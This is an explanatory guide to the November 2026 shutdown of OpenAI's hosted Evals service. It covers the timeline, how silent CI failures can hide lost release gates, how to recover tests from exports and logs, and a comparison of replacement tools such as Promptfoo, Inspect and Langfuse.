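# The shutdown of OpenAI's hosted Evals service and how to move its tests

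## What OpenAI shut down, when, and what remains

OpenAI Evals was a service on OpenAI's developer platform for testing applications that use language models. Software teams could store tests there, run them against a model, and read the results in a web dashboard or fetch them through an API. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the service. It made existing tests read-only on October 31 and set November 30 as the shutdown date. It advised customers to move to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose maker OpenAI had agreed to buy in March.

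OpenAI also publishes a separate body of code on GitHub under the name openai/evals. The shutdown concerns the hosted service and not that code.

### What an eval is

An eval, short for evaluation, is a repeatable test of an AI application. It has inputs, a way to produce outputs from them, and rules for scoring the outputs.

OpenAI explains the idea with the example of an IT help desk. A company wants a model to sort support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. A developer writes a prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each ticket, telling it to answer with only one of those words. To test the prompt, the developer collects some tickets and has a person write down the right label for each. Each labeled ticket is a test case. A monitor that won't turn on is Hardware, being unable to exit the text editor vim is Software, and a request for the best restaurants in Cleveland is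 Other.

The grader is the rule that scores an output. In this example, it compares the model's answer with the human's label and passes only an exact match, so "Hardware issue" would fail even though a person would accept it. The company probably wants an exact match because the software that routes the ticket needs a single word. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a friendly reply to a customer, hosted Evals also had model graders, which use a language model to score or label the output.

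A run is one execution of the eval over its test cases with a given model and prompt. OpenAI's sample run on the three tickets produced three passes, no failures and no errors. Errors are counted separately from wrong answers because they occur when a test case breaks before it can be graded. The sample run used 172 tokens, the pieces of text OpenAI bills by, so it cost a small fraction of a cent.

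Most of the value comes from running the same eval again later. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper model. The new model might sort the tickets just as well but answer in full sentences, which would break the routing, or it might start putting vim complaints under Other. A developer who tries a few tickets by hand could easily miss either problem. With three hundred labeled tickets, the pass count would drop and the developer could see which rows had changed. This is why OpenAI recommends evals especially to developers who are upgrading or trying a new model, and the same reasoning applies to a reworded prompt.

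Some teams use an eval as a release gate, which automatically blocks a software release when tests fail. When hosted Evals ends, these teams lose that check as well as a dashboard. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a failed one, because the release system may still show a pass.

### How the service grew

OpenAI published the openai/evals code in 2023. Developers download it and run it themselves. OpenAI later added a hosted version to its dashboard. In a forum post, *Evals in the OpenAI dashboard*, it promoted the hosted version as a place where developers could compare models and improve prompts using their own test data.

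OpenAI released the Evals API on April 9, 2025. Mumba (2025) notes in *How to Use OpenAI's Evals API* that the dashboard had already offered evaluation for some time. The API let developers define tests and start runs from their own programs. This matters for release gates because continuous integration (CI), the system that builds and tests software after each change, can call an API, while having it operate a web page isn't practical.

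The last large expansion came on October 6, 2025, with OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). AgentKit was a set of tools for building agents, programs in which a model works through several steps and uses other software along the way. Evals gained four features at that point, which mcp.directory's *OpenAI is winding down Agent Builder and Evals* lists:

- Datasets, a spreadsheet-like view for collecting test cases and commenting on outputs
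- trace grading, which scores the record of the steps an agent took and not only its final answer
- automated prompt optimization, which rewrites a prompt using grader results and human comments
- support for testing models from other companies

OpenAI announced the shutdown about eight months later. Counting to November 30, 2026, the October features lasted less than fourteen months and the API just under twenty.

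### The timetable and the notice period

OpenAI announced the shutdown on June 3 and set it for November 30, 180 days later. Customers could keep working for the first 150 days, until existing evals became read-only on October 31. OpenAI did not define "read-only" in its timetable, but a run adds a new record to the platform, so the safe assumption is that new runs stopped that day too. If so, a team using the service as a live release gate would have lost that gate a month before the official shutdown.

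OpenAI promises minimum notice periods before retiring models, but not before retiring API endpoints or products such as Evals. On its deprecations page, it commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialized variants and image generation models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

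So OpenAI broke no promise with its Evals notice. The notice period would have been just short of the six-month minimum for models, since six months from June 3 is December 3.

OpenAI's notice periods for products have varied. The Assistants API, an earlier service for building agents, got a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The Videos API got six months. Self-serve fine-tuning lets customers train their own versions of OpenAI's models. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed it to organizations that had never used it, and notified developers the same day. The Evals notice was ordinary by comparison. OpenAI doesn't always give the six-month minimum for models either. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum about the lack of required notice.

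### Whether the service is actually off

OpenAI carried out the read-only step. By November 18, it had changed the status of the Evals dashboard, API and graders to "Read-only". Agent Builder and prompt objects, which had the same shutdown date, were still listed as "Deprecated".

The schedule and the move to read-only are confirmed. The dashboard and API very likely went offline on November 30, but that is an inference. On November 24, OpenAI still described the shutdown as "scheduled" in its guide to Evals, and Gonzales used the same word on December 1, the day after the planned shutdown. OpenAI's firmest wording is in an update to the AgentKit announcement, which says Evals will no longer be available from November 30 onward, but OpenAI wrote that update on June 3.

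OpenAI's shutdown lists contain mistakes, so the date given for Evals should be treated with some caution. In August 2026, OpenAI listed one old model, gpt-4-1106-preview, both as shut down in March and as due to shut down in October. A former customer can check whether Evals is still running by opening the dashboard or sending a request to the API. The answer makes little difference for planning, since a service running past its shutdown date would presumably still be read-only.

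### What ended and what remains

On June 3, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two other products on the same date as Evals. One was Agent Builder, a visual canvas for assembling agent workflows. The other was prompt objects, reusable prompts that developers stored on OpenAI's platform and called by ID. A team that kept its tests in Evals and the prompts under test in prompt objects therefore had to move both by that date.

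| Part | End date | Where OpenAI directs users |
|---|---|---|
| Evals dashboard and Evals API | November 30, 2026 | Promptfoo |
| Graders for evals | November 30, 2026 | Promptfoo |
| Datasets | Not listed separately; almost certainly the same day | No separate replacement |
| Prompt objects and their API | November 30, 2026 | The application's own code |
| Agent Builder | November 30, 2026 | Agents SDK or workspace agents |
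| ChatKit | None announced | Remains available |
| Creation of new fine-tuning jobs | January 6, 2027, for customers still active | No direct replacement |
| Existing fine-tuned models | When the underlying model retires | The replacement for that model |
| openai/evals code on GitHub | Not part of the notice | Not applicable |

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's open-source code library for building agents. Workspace agents are created in plain language inside a ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace. AgentKit included Agent Builder and ChatKit, a toolkit for putting a chat window into a product. ChatKit continues, so AgentKit as a whole did not end. Classmethod (2026) reviewed AgentKit's components and found that not all of them were shut down. The Connector Registry, where administrators manage links to outside data, was also absent from the shutdown notice, according to mcp.directory.

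The Evals code on GitHub is easy to confuse with the hosted service. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the Evals shutdown, one developer trying to help another had to ask which one the other was using. The GitHub code runs on a developer's own machine, so shutting down the platform does not disable it.

OpenAI also still offers a way to score outputs, the Decisions API. OpenAI's *Decisions* explains that developers can use it to check conditions, choose from fixed options, and score text and images against a rubric. This is close to what a model grader did with a single output. But OpenAI has not presented the API as the successor to Evals, and a developer who used it that way would still need somewhere to keep test cases and compare runs.

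**Datasets.** OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear whether Datasets survived. On November 24, six days before the shutdown date, OpenAI still suggested in its guide to Evals that newcomers try Datasets instead. In its migration guide of June 3, OpenAI (2026) also wrote that features such as dataset review and prompt iteration "remain in OpenAI". Someone reading quickly could conclude that they could keep using Datasets.

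There is stronger evidence that Datasets shut down with Evals, though OpenAI has never said so explicitly. OpenAI put the Evals shutdown notice, with the same dates, near the top of *Getting started with datasets*. Datasets was a tab on the platform's evaluation page, and OpenAI listed the Evals dashboard among the things it would shut down. OpenAI had also designed Datasets to work with saved prompts, which were due to end the same day. The line about features that remain in OpenAI is in a table comparing the two tools, and a few lines earlier OpenAI counts "related dataset workflows" as part of Evals. The line most likely means that these features don't carry over to Promptfoo, not that they would outlive the service. Datasets almost certainly went with the rest, so it isn't safe to leave test data there.

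**Graders for fine-tuning.** OpenAI used the word "grader" in two settings, and only one of them ended in November. In an eval, a grader scores outputs so that people can judge an application. In some kinds of fine-tuning, a grader scores outputs during training, and the training process adjusts the model toward higher scores. OpenAI tied the eval graders to the Evals shutdown and left the fine-tuning ones to the timetable for self-serve fine-tuning:

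- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From July 2, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create jobs.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers can't create new jobs either.

A customer who is still active can therefore start a training job with a grader for about another month. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. For example, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working on January 14, eight days after the last new jobs. None of this helps a team that used graders only for testing. Grader documentation that still looks current may well be about training.

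### Why OpenAI ended it

OpenAI has given no public reason for the shutdown. It wrote only that it was "winding down" the product, in both the announcement and the migration guide. In the guide it also praises Promptfoo as more flexible and more portable, which is a reason to use Promptfoo but doesn't explain why OpenAI had to close Evals. OpenAI has explained other removals. It attributed the retirement of some old GPT models to reliability, simpler choices for developers and declining usage, and it ended the Assistants API after deciding to bring its features to the newer Responses API, which it considers easier to use.

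In a forum thread about the end of prompt objects, also titled *Deprecation notice*, one developer wrote that OpenAI "hasn't really explained it". The developer noted that the Assistants API, Agent Builder and prompt objects had all kept customers' work on OpenAI's servers, and that each removal moved that work into customers' own code. The developer considered this extra work, but saw one benefit in having everything in your own code, since OpenAI then has nothing hosted left to remove.

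The replacements fit that reading fairly well. Prompts go into application code, Agent Builder workflows can become programs written with the Agents SDK, and a Promptfoo test is a configuration file that can sit next to the application it tests. But OpenAI still hosts agents, both through its Agents API, a managed cloud service for running them, and as workspace agents inside ChatGPT. A narrower version of the developers' theory might hold up, in which OpenAI is phasing out storage of what developers write (prompts, tests, workflow diagrams) but still runs things for them. Workspace agents would be an exception even to that, because people write those on OpenAI's platform too.

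A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI didn't want to maintain two testing tools, though it hasn't said this either. It agreed in March to buy the maker of a rival tool and announced in June that it would shut down its own.

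## Finding what depended on Evals and recovering the tests

A team that used hosted Evals as a release gate may have lost the gate without noticing. A CI system decides whether a step succeeded mainly by its exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success. If the step that called OpenAI returns zero for any reason other than a passed eval, CI marks the step as successful and the release goes out without having passed the eval.

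Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam call this a silent failure in *On the Illusion of Success* (2025). They studied 142,387 CI jobs from 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, and found that developers had rerun 11% of the jobs reported as successful. About 35% of those reruns came more than a day later. A rerun doesn't prove that the first attempt failed, since some developers rerun jobs out of habit, but the delay suggests that people often noticed a problem only when a later step was missing something. Test jobs were among the most likely to be rerun. The study covers ordinary software and predates the shutdown, so we can't use it to estimate how many Evals users have this problem.

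### How a release passes without a test

The simplest cause is an ignored error. Since the shutdown, a script that tries to start a run on OpenAI should get an error, but it may continue anyway. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so if the call to OpenAI fails and the next line prints "Evals finished", the step succeeds. The command-line tool curl, which many scripts use to send web requests, reports success (exit code 0) even when the server returns an error, unless the developer adds an option such as `--fail`. Teams can also configure the CI system to allow a step to fail, which is tempting with AI tests because their scores vary from run to run. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 12% of the studied builds had actively ignored failures.

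An ignored error usually leaves an error message in the log, followed by steps that continue as normal. The message can be easy to miss; in one job that Aïdasso and colleagues examined, the only sign of a failed web request was the phrase "invalid_blocks" in a log that otherwise looked fine. They also sorted 92 public reports of silent failures on GitLab, a CI platform, and found 17 that involved ignored exit codes and three that involved curl's silent option, which hides error messages. One fix they list for ignored exit codes is to put `set -e` near the top of a shell script, which stops the script after most command failures.

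A skipped step leaves even less evidence. Many CI steps run only if a condition is met, such as an API key being present. If someone deletes the key, the step stops running and the build can still pass. A developer may also have switched the step off in November because it was blocking every release, and then forgotten about it. The log may show the word "skipped", a step that takes one second instead of several minutes, or no entry at all. Comparing a recent log with one from September makes the change easier to spot.

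Some scripts count zero tests as a pass. When a script requested an eval run, OpenAI queued the run and responded immediately. In OpenAI's example response, the status is "queued" and the counts for total, errored, failed and passed tests are all zero. A script that checks only whether "failed" equals zero would pass before any test case had run, and could have been doing so for months while the service still worked. After the shutdown, a script that reads a missing count as zero will also find no failures, because an error message contains no counts. In the log, these false passes show a total of zero or no total.

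The read-only month may have produced another false pass. A script that tried to start a run, ignored the error, and then fetched the latest completed run would have found an old result, probably a passing one. Its log looks normal except that the same run ID appears in build after build, with a creation time earlier than the build.

Other pipelines waited for a webhook, a message that OpenAI sends to a customer's server when something happens. OpenAI had separate webhook events for runs that succeeded, failed or were canceled. Without runs, OpenAI sends none of these events, and it sends no notice that they have stopped. Someone will notice a pipeline that waits forever, but not one that gives up after ten minutes and continues, although its log should contain a timeout. OpenAI retries failed deliveries for up to 72 hours, so if nothing has arrived by then, a late message is unlikely. The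 team will probably have to look for deliveries in its own server's logs, because developers in the forum thread *Need more info about webhooks* were still asking OpenAI for delivery logs.

One check covers all of these cases. For each release pipeline, the team can look for the most recent log with a new run ID, the status "completed" and a total that matches the number of test cases. Every release after that date went out without the eval, and the team can decide which of those to recheck by hand.

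### Searching for everything that used the service

Release pipelines are only some of the places where a team may have used Evals. A full search goes through the following:

1. **Code.** Search every repository, including old branches, for `/v1/evals`, `evals.create`, `evals.runs` and `output_items`. IDs are also worth searching for, since those in OpenAI's examples start with `eval_` or `evalrun_`.
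2. **CI scripts and settings.** Eval IDs often sit in a CI system's stored variables, where a code search won't find them.
3. **Scheduled jobs.** A nightly eval may run from a cloud scheduler, a notebook or one person's server. If it has been failing since October, the alerts may be going to someone who has left.
4. **Webhooks.** OpenAI keeps these on a settings page for each project, so someone has to open every project and look for subscriptions to eval events. The messages carried only a run's ID, so the receiving code probably called the Evals API to get the scores.
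5. **Uploaded files.** Test data went to OpenAI's file storage with the purpose "evals". Files can outlive the code that used them, so they may point to evals nobody remembers.
6. **Dashboard links.** Each run came with a link to a report page. Search wikis, chat channels, tickets and release checklists for links to OpenAI's platform that contain the word "evaluation".
7. **People.** Anyone could run an eval from the dashboard without writing code. A lawyer or a support manager may have read fifty outputs before each prompt change, and no search of the code will find that.

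OpenAI promises to email customers affected by a shutdown, so anyone who received the June 3 notice probably belongs to an organization or project that used Evals. It's worth asking around for that email.

For each eval found, the team should write down who owns it, what it protects, when it last ran, and where its prompt, test cases and graders are. The gaps are usually in the last item.

### What an export contains

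In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer couldn't find a button that OpenAI's migration guide mentioned at the time, for exporting an eval as a runnable Promptfoo configuration. Another user copied out the guide's steps, but the third step referred to a menu that didn't exist in the developer's dashboard. The second user then found an Export option behind a three-dot menu. The developer said it seemed to download only a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line, rather than a configuration Promptfoo could run.

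A reply signed "Mark G." described two exports. The runnable configuration has all the prompts, models, test cases and scoring rules needed to repeat the test, while the JSONL file has the results of a past run. Mark G. added that some types of eval couldn't be exported as a Promptfoo configuration.

Nobody in the thread reported seeing the button. OpenAI's guide now describes rebuilding an eval by hand and notes that this "does not require an OpenAI Evals export feature". OpenAI appears to have removed the export steps from the guide. The button may have worked for some customers, but a team planning its migration now should assume it will have to rebuild its tests by hand.

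A saved results file is more useful than the thread suggests. According to OpenAI's *Output Items*, each result fetched through the API includes the test case, the messages sent to the model, the answer, the model's name and settings such as temperature. It also includes each grader's name, type and score, and whether the answer passed.

That is most of a test. In the IT help desk example, every saved input would have the same instructions, which are the prompt, followed by a different ticket, which comes from the test case. The file doesn't include the full definition of the grader. It might show that a string-check grader called "Match output to human label" passed an answer, but not which two pieces of text it compared or how strictly. A developer can guess a simple rule like this and check the guess against the saved verdicts. A model grader is harder to recover because its definition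 includes the instructions given to the judging model, which nobody can reliably work out from a column of scores.

The file the dashboard produced is laid out differently from the API's results. In a forum post titled *Evals API*, a developer compared the two and found the model's outputs under different field names, so a script written for one format may not read the other. The developer was also testing file search, a tool that lets a model look up passages in uploaded documents. The search results were blank in both formats for every item, even when the model had clearly found and cited something. A team that tested a document assistant this way can recover the questions and answers, but not the passages the model read.

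### What the API still returns

OpenAI defines "shut down" as no longer accessible, and its notice doesn't mention a grace period or a way to download data afterward. If an Evals request still returns anything, the team should save it immediately.

Access may end partway through, so it's best to save the eval definitions first, because they contain the graders, then the runs, and then the individual results. Results come in pages, so a script that makes one request may save only the first page. An error about a key or permissions may just mean that the key belongs to a different project, not that the data is gone.

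Uploaded test files are more likely to have survived because they are in OpenAI's general file storage, which isn't part of the Evals shutdown. OpenAI's *Files* explains that files for batch jobs expire after 30 days by default, but other files stay until someone deletes them, unless the uploader set an expiry date. The test data should therefore still be there.

OpenAI has an endpoint for downloading a file's contents but doesn't say whether it works for eval files, and the API has blocked downloads of other kinds. In the forum thread *File uploads error*, a developer reported that the API wouldn't return files with the purpose "user_data". In *Not allowed to download files of purpose*, another developer could list and delete files marked "assistants" but not download them. A failed download alone is not a good reason to delete an eval file.

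Even if OpenAI refuses a download, the file list still gives each file's name, size and upload date, which can help someone find the original. For example, if the list shows a file called tickets.jsonl uploaded in March, someone can look for it on a colleague's laptop. Requesting the full list is safer than filtering by purpose, because OpenAI documents "evals" as a purpose for uploads but not for listed files.

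### Recovering tests when nobody saved an export

Before starting, copy the CI logs somewhere safe. GitHub Actions, a widely used CI service, deletes logs after 90 days by default, so the log of a run from October 31 would disappear around January 29. With the logs saved, the team can work through its sources in this order, from the most complete to the most laborious:

1. **The scripts that created and ran the eval.** The script that created it has the graders and the format of the test data. The prompt and model are usually in the script that started the runs, which may be a separate file.
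2. **Version control.** The history may still have scripts that someone deleted, along with old prompts and test files. Some teams also defined their evals in Terraform, a tool for describing cloud services in text files. OpenAI's *Evals* shows that such a definition, under the name `openai_eval`, includes the data format and the graders. Terraform also keeps a state file, which may have a copy.
3. **Uploaded files**, if OpenAI still allows the download, or the originals if it doesn't.
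4. **CI logs.** The sample code in OpenAI's guide to Evals prints the whole run, including the prompt, the model, the test file's ID and the pass counts. Many developers will have copied that code.
5. **Production logs.** These have real inputs and the application's real answers, but not the right answers.
6. **New human labeling.** People read the inputs and write down what the answer should have been.

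OpenAI let developers give a run its test cases by pointing to an uploaded file or by including the rows in the request. If a script included the rows and then printed the run, the log may contain the whole test set. A printed run can also include more than one model name. The sample run in OpenAI's guide lists gpt-4.1 as the model but has gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in its usage record. It's best to write down both names and check the application's settings from that time.

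Some evals never had a test file because their runs used stored completions, which are past model responses kept on OpenAI's platform. Developers selected them with filters such as a date range. The shutdown notice doesn't mention stored completions, so they may still be available. If they are, the filters in an old script show which ones the eval used.

If someone built an eval in the dashboard, there may be no script to recover. The team can still look for its test file, but the graders may exist only in the memory of the person who wrote them. That person should write down what counted as a good answer before they forget, even if nobody will rebuild the test until spring.

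Labeling new examples is slow and can go wrong in ways that aren't obvious. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, which draws on work using language models to find leaked passwords and keys, warns that real inputs are often ambiguous, labels may be inconsistent, important context may be missing or cut off, and a test set may not match the inputs the application receives in production. A random sample from the logs helps with that last problem, but it will contain few of the rare mistakes that matter most, so the team rebuilding the tests should add known failures from complaints and bug reports. Two people should label some of the same items without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree often, the instructions are probably unclear, and a grader built on those labels would be unreliable too. The team should also remove customers' personal details from production data before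 putting the test cases in a code repository.

### What to move first

Tests that block releases should move first. Without them, each new release can reach customers with a fault, and a pipeline that still shows green gives people false confidence. Until the team has built a new release check, someone can run twenty or thirty of the old test cases by hand before each release and read the answers, which is tedious but far better than no testing.

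Tests for expensive or dangerous errors come next, even if they never blocked a release. For example, a support assistant might promise refunds the company doesn't give, or reveal one customer's details to another. A team with several release gates can prioritize them the same way, and a check for leaked customer data should come before a check on the length of replies. The remaining tests can wait until someone next changes the prompt or model they cover.

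Some teams have to change models within days, because OpenAI plans to remove several older models on December 11, including the original GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 and o3. Tests for applications that use one of these models should move first, regardless of what they cover. The deadline also affects teams that planned to keep one of these models as the judge in a model grader.

A team doesn't have to move tests for features that no longer exist, tests that duplicate others, tests whose results nobody has looked at in a year, or tests where no one can explain what a failure would mean. Whether to keep a test that always passes depends on what it checks. If it checks something trivial, such as whether the reply is in English, it probably isn't worth moving. But a test that checks whether a health app tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance is worth keeping even after years of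 passes, because the next model could fail it.

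## Choosing a replacement

Some teams need to replace only part of what hosted Evals did. A team that only checks whether 300 support tickets still get the right label can use a short script, while a company whose lawyers review answers needs something closer to the old dashboard.

### What to compare

A team should first find out where a tool stores test cases and the model's answers, and for how long, because this can rule the tool out. Test cases taken from production may contain customers' details, and so may the answers. Some companies can't send this data to another supplier, so they need software they run themselves.

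The choice also depends on who will use the tool. Developers can run tests from a command line, but a support manager who used to read outputs on OpenAI's dashboard probably won't. If non-developers approve changes, they need a web page they can open without installing anything, and ideally a way to mark an answer as wrong.

Teams that may change suppliers should check which companies' models a tool can call. OpenAI's Evals API could test another company's model only if that model accepted requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*.

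Tests of an agent need to check more than its final answer. If a support agent writes "Your refund is on its way," the message reads the same whether the agent called the refund tool once, twice or never. Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation* recommends measuring the path the agent took, its use of tools, whether it completed the task and how well it handled a conversation of several turns. A testing tool can check the path only if it receives a record of the agent's steps.

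Even with free software, the team pays the model provider for every test answer and again each time a model grades one. Companies that sell a paid version of an open-source tool often charge for sharing results and controlling who sees them, so a team with human reviewers is more likely to need the paid version.

A team that has lost hosted Evals will want to know how hard the next tool is to leave. The forum user who clicked Export in hosted Evals got a file of old results, not a test that could run again. A good way to check a new tool is to build one small test in it, export everything, and try to rebuild the test from the export alone. An open-source license helps, because a team can keep running its copy even if the maker stops maintaining the tool. But the test cases are harder to replace than the software, so they belong in plain files in the team's own code repository, whichever tool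 it picks.

### What Promptfoo offers

With Promptfoo, a developer lists the prompts, models, test cases and assertions (Promptfoo's name for scoring rules) in a configuration file and runs them with one command, which works both on a laptop and in CI. A second command opens the results in a browser, where the developer can compare the models' answers side by side.

Promptfoo supports OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Amazon Bedrock and many others, including Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer. The investment research firm Sacra notes that it can also test a finished application through its web address, so a team can check the output customers get as well as the bare model's output.

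Promptfoo's free version includes every evaluation feature and every provider, according to its *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. It is limited to 10,000 probes a month. A probe is a request sent during red teaming (deliberately attacking an application to find weaknesses), so ordinary evals shouldn't count toward the limit.

Promptfoo's free version is weakest at sharing results. It limits sharing and lacks team management and access roles, which come only with the paid versions, priced by quote. A team can host the free version on its own server, but it would have to control access some other way.

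Promptfoo runs on the user's machine but sends each prompt to the company that provides the model, so its README's claim that "your prompts never leave your machine" is too strong. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* says more precisely that requests go straight to that provider and that Promptfoo's team can't see them. The exception is the `share` command, which uploads inputs and outputs and keeps them for two weeks. Nobody should use it on customer data without permission, and two weeks is too short for a permanent record.

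Promptfoo also collects usage data by default. It records which commands people run and which types of assertion they use, but not prompts, outputs or test cases. Its FAQ states that it collects no personally identifiable information, but its *Telemetry* page lists the user's email address among the data it sends when the local settings contain account details. Setting `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns off telemetry.

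Promptfoo can check which tools an agent used, with what arguments and in what order, but this takes some work to set up. In its example for the OpenAI Agents SDK, Promptfoo passes the agent an identifier at the start of a test. A small piece of code inside the agent then converts the record of the agent's steps into a standard format and sends it back under that identifier. Without this code, Promptfoo receives only the final answer and can't detect, for example, whether the agent issued one refund or two. Promptfoo's *Evaluate Coding Agents* covers agents that write software, including OpenAI's Codex and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK.

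Leaving Promptfoo looks fairly easy. Langfuse, which makes a competing tool, has a guide for migrating from Promptfoo. Test cases become rows in a dataset, fixed rules become code, and model-graded assertions become Langfuse's own LLM judges. Langfuse has an incentive to make the move look simple, but the guide is plausible because a Promptfoo configuration is readable text. Sacra expects Promptfoo to become hard to replace once a company relies on it for code reviews, shared dashboards and compliance reports, though that applies mostly to customers of the paid version.

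### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that create and run AI agents. OpenAI also promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the terms.

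The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, made a more specific promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, writing that the tool would remain open source and continue to support diverse providers and models. They didn't say for how long, or how many people would work on the free version. According to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, Promptfoo had grown to 23 people by then, and D'Angelo said the team would build inside Frontier after the deal closed. The people who maintain the free tool therefore also have a commercial product to build.

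The deal has almost certainly closed. Promptfoo announced in a README update dated March 16 that it "has joined OpenAI", and a later version reads "is now part of OpenAI". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate notice of the closing.

So far, the founders' promises have held. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took its data from GitHub on November 9, found the same permissive MIT license as before, a release from October 25 and a code change made that day. Support for rivals' models hasn't obviously lagged either. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as an addition in version 0.121.6, before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in version 0.121.9.

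Control of the project is less settled. After the announcement, the AI company TinyFish pointed out that OpenAI hadn't described any barrier between the open-source project and its own enterprise product. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced one since. Such a barrier could, for example, give outside contributors a say over which providers Promptfoo supports.

### Does it matter that OpenAI owns the tool?

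OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which companies use to decide whether to buy OpenAI's models or a competitor's. TinyFish argued that developers had adopted the tool because no model company owned it. Sacra expects some buyers to prefer a neutral supplier because the conflict of interest is visible, even if Promptfoo continues to test every model equally well.

The conflict of interest is not new for a team coming from hosted Evals, which OpenAI also owned. It matters most to a team about to sign a large contract based on a comparison of models, and little to one that uses a single model and only wants to know whether a recent change broke anything.

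Ownership could affect such a comparison, though an exact-match test leaves almost no room for bias because the answer either is "Hardware" or isn't. A model grader leaves more room, since the choice of judge can affect the scores and many users keep the tool's default judge. TinyFish noted that Promptfoo's default grader for red teaming ran on GPT-5. That default was already in place when OpenAI announced the purchase, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's influence, but it shows that a tool's default can determine which company's model does the grading. OpenAI could also be slow to support a rival's new model, or prioritize the features its own customers want.

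In another article, TinyFish argued that whoever owns the testing tools influences which failures people look for, and that outsiders would find this harder to detect than skewed scores. Ganglani (2026), in *LLM Eval Frameworks Compared*, connected the purchase with a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wants the industry to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Ganglani found it awkward that a company proposing a new measure also owns a major tool for the existing ones. But Pachocki's proposal is for measuring raw models, while teams that use Promptfoo mostly test the applications they build on them, so the essay is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do with the tool. TinyFish's concern is a reasonable guess about incentives, but nobody has shown that this influence has occurred.

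Promptfoo's open code should ease fears of rigged scoring, because anyone can read how it compares two pieces of text. A rule that favored OpenAI would be embarrassing and fairly easy to find. But customers can't tell from the code whether the default judge prefers answers from its own model family, because that preference would be inside the model. They also can't tell from the code which features are missing or why.

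Running the tests locally addresses a different concern, that OpenAI could see how its competitors' models perform for a given customer. Promptfoo sends requests for Claude to Anthropic, not through OpenAI. But if the judge is an OpenAI model, Promptfoo sends it Claude's answers to score, so OpenAI still receives them. Running the tests locally also doesn't remove bias, since a skewed test gives the same skewed result on any machine.

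If OpenAI neglected Promptfoo or changed the license on later versions, the MIT license would still let other developers fork the existing code, which means copying it and continuing it as a separate project. A team could also stay on an old version, which would probably work for a while, but someone would have to update the code as model providers changed their APIs. TinyFish argued that a fork wouldn't bring with it Promptfoo's contributors or the large companies that use it. It would be risky for a small team to count on maintaining a fork itself. The possibility of a fork still puts some pressure on OpenAI, because a popular one would take users away from the official version.

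Independence wouldn't have guaranteed that the tool lasted, either. Before the purchase, users depended on a two-year-old startup with investors to repay.

A team that uses Promptfoo to choose between suppliers can reduce the risk with little effort. It can score answers with exact rules wherever possible, pick a judge model from a company outside the comparison, and record the judge model's name and the Promptfoo version. Before the team signs a contract, someone should read fifty pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. If that person disagrees with the scores, the team should find out why before trusting either.

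### The alternatives

**Inspect.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models and agents, under the MIT license. Agent Security Index recorded a release on November 7. Tests are Python programs, which gives developers a lot of control but makes the tests harder for anyone else to edit. The institute doesn't sell models, so Inspect avoids Promptfoo's conflict of interest. Inspect has about 3,200 stars on GitHub to Promptfoo's 27,000, so developers will probably find fewer examples to copy.

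The shutdown doesn't affect the **openai/evals** code on GitHub, but that code isn't an offline copy of the dashboard, so a team would still have to rebuild its tests. OpenAI also owns this code but recommends Promptfoo instead. Using openai/evals makes sense mainly for teams that already do. Other teams should check how recently OpenAI has updated it before investing time.

**Microsoft Foundry.** Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has graders that use the OpenAI Evals API. Microsoft may run its own copy of that API, in which case OpenAI's shutdown needn't affect the graders, but this isn't clear from Microsoft's documentation. The graders check for matching text, measure similarity, or ask a model for a label or a score. If they keep working, Foundry may be the easiest place to move tests, since its exact-match grader even has the same name, `string_check`, as the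 one in OpenAI's help desk example. A team already on Foundry should run one grader on two answers, one that should pass and one that should fail, and ask Microsoft how long it will support the graders. Until Microsoft answers, building anything new on them would be unwise.

**Langfuse.** Companies can use Langfuse as a hosted service or run it on their own servers. It stores test cases and results centrally and records both human annotations and automatic scores. In autumn 2026, Langfuse added charts that compare scores across runs and a view for comparing answers one by one. It can also export scores to a customer's own storage on a schedule, along with the annotation or grader behind each score. Many Evals users ended up with only a results file, which contains far less. An older edition of Langfuse's *Pricing* lists the core features as free under an MIT license for companies that host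 it themselves, but charges extra for audit logs and permissions for individual projects. Those companies also have to maintain the servers, and the tests are written as code.

**LangSmith** is a hosted service run by LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building agents. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* explains that the service checks an agent's steps with `agentevals`, a separate open-source package. A team that leaves LangSmith can therefore keep its rules for judging those steps, which makes leaving a little easier.

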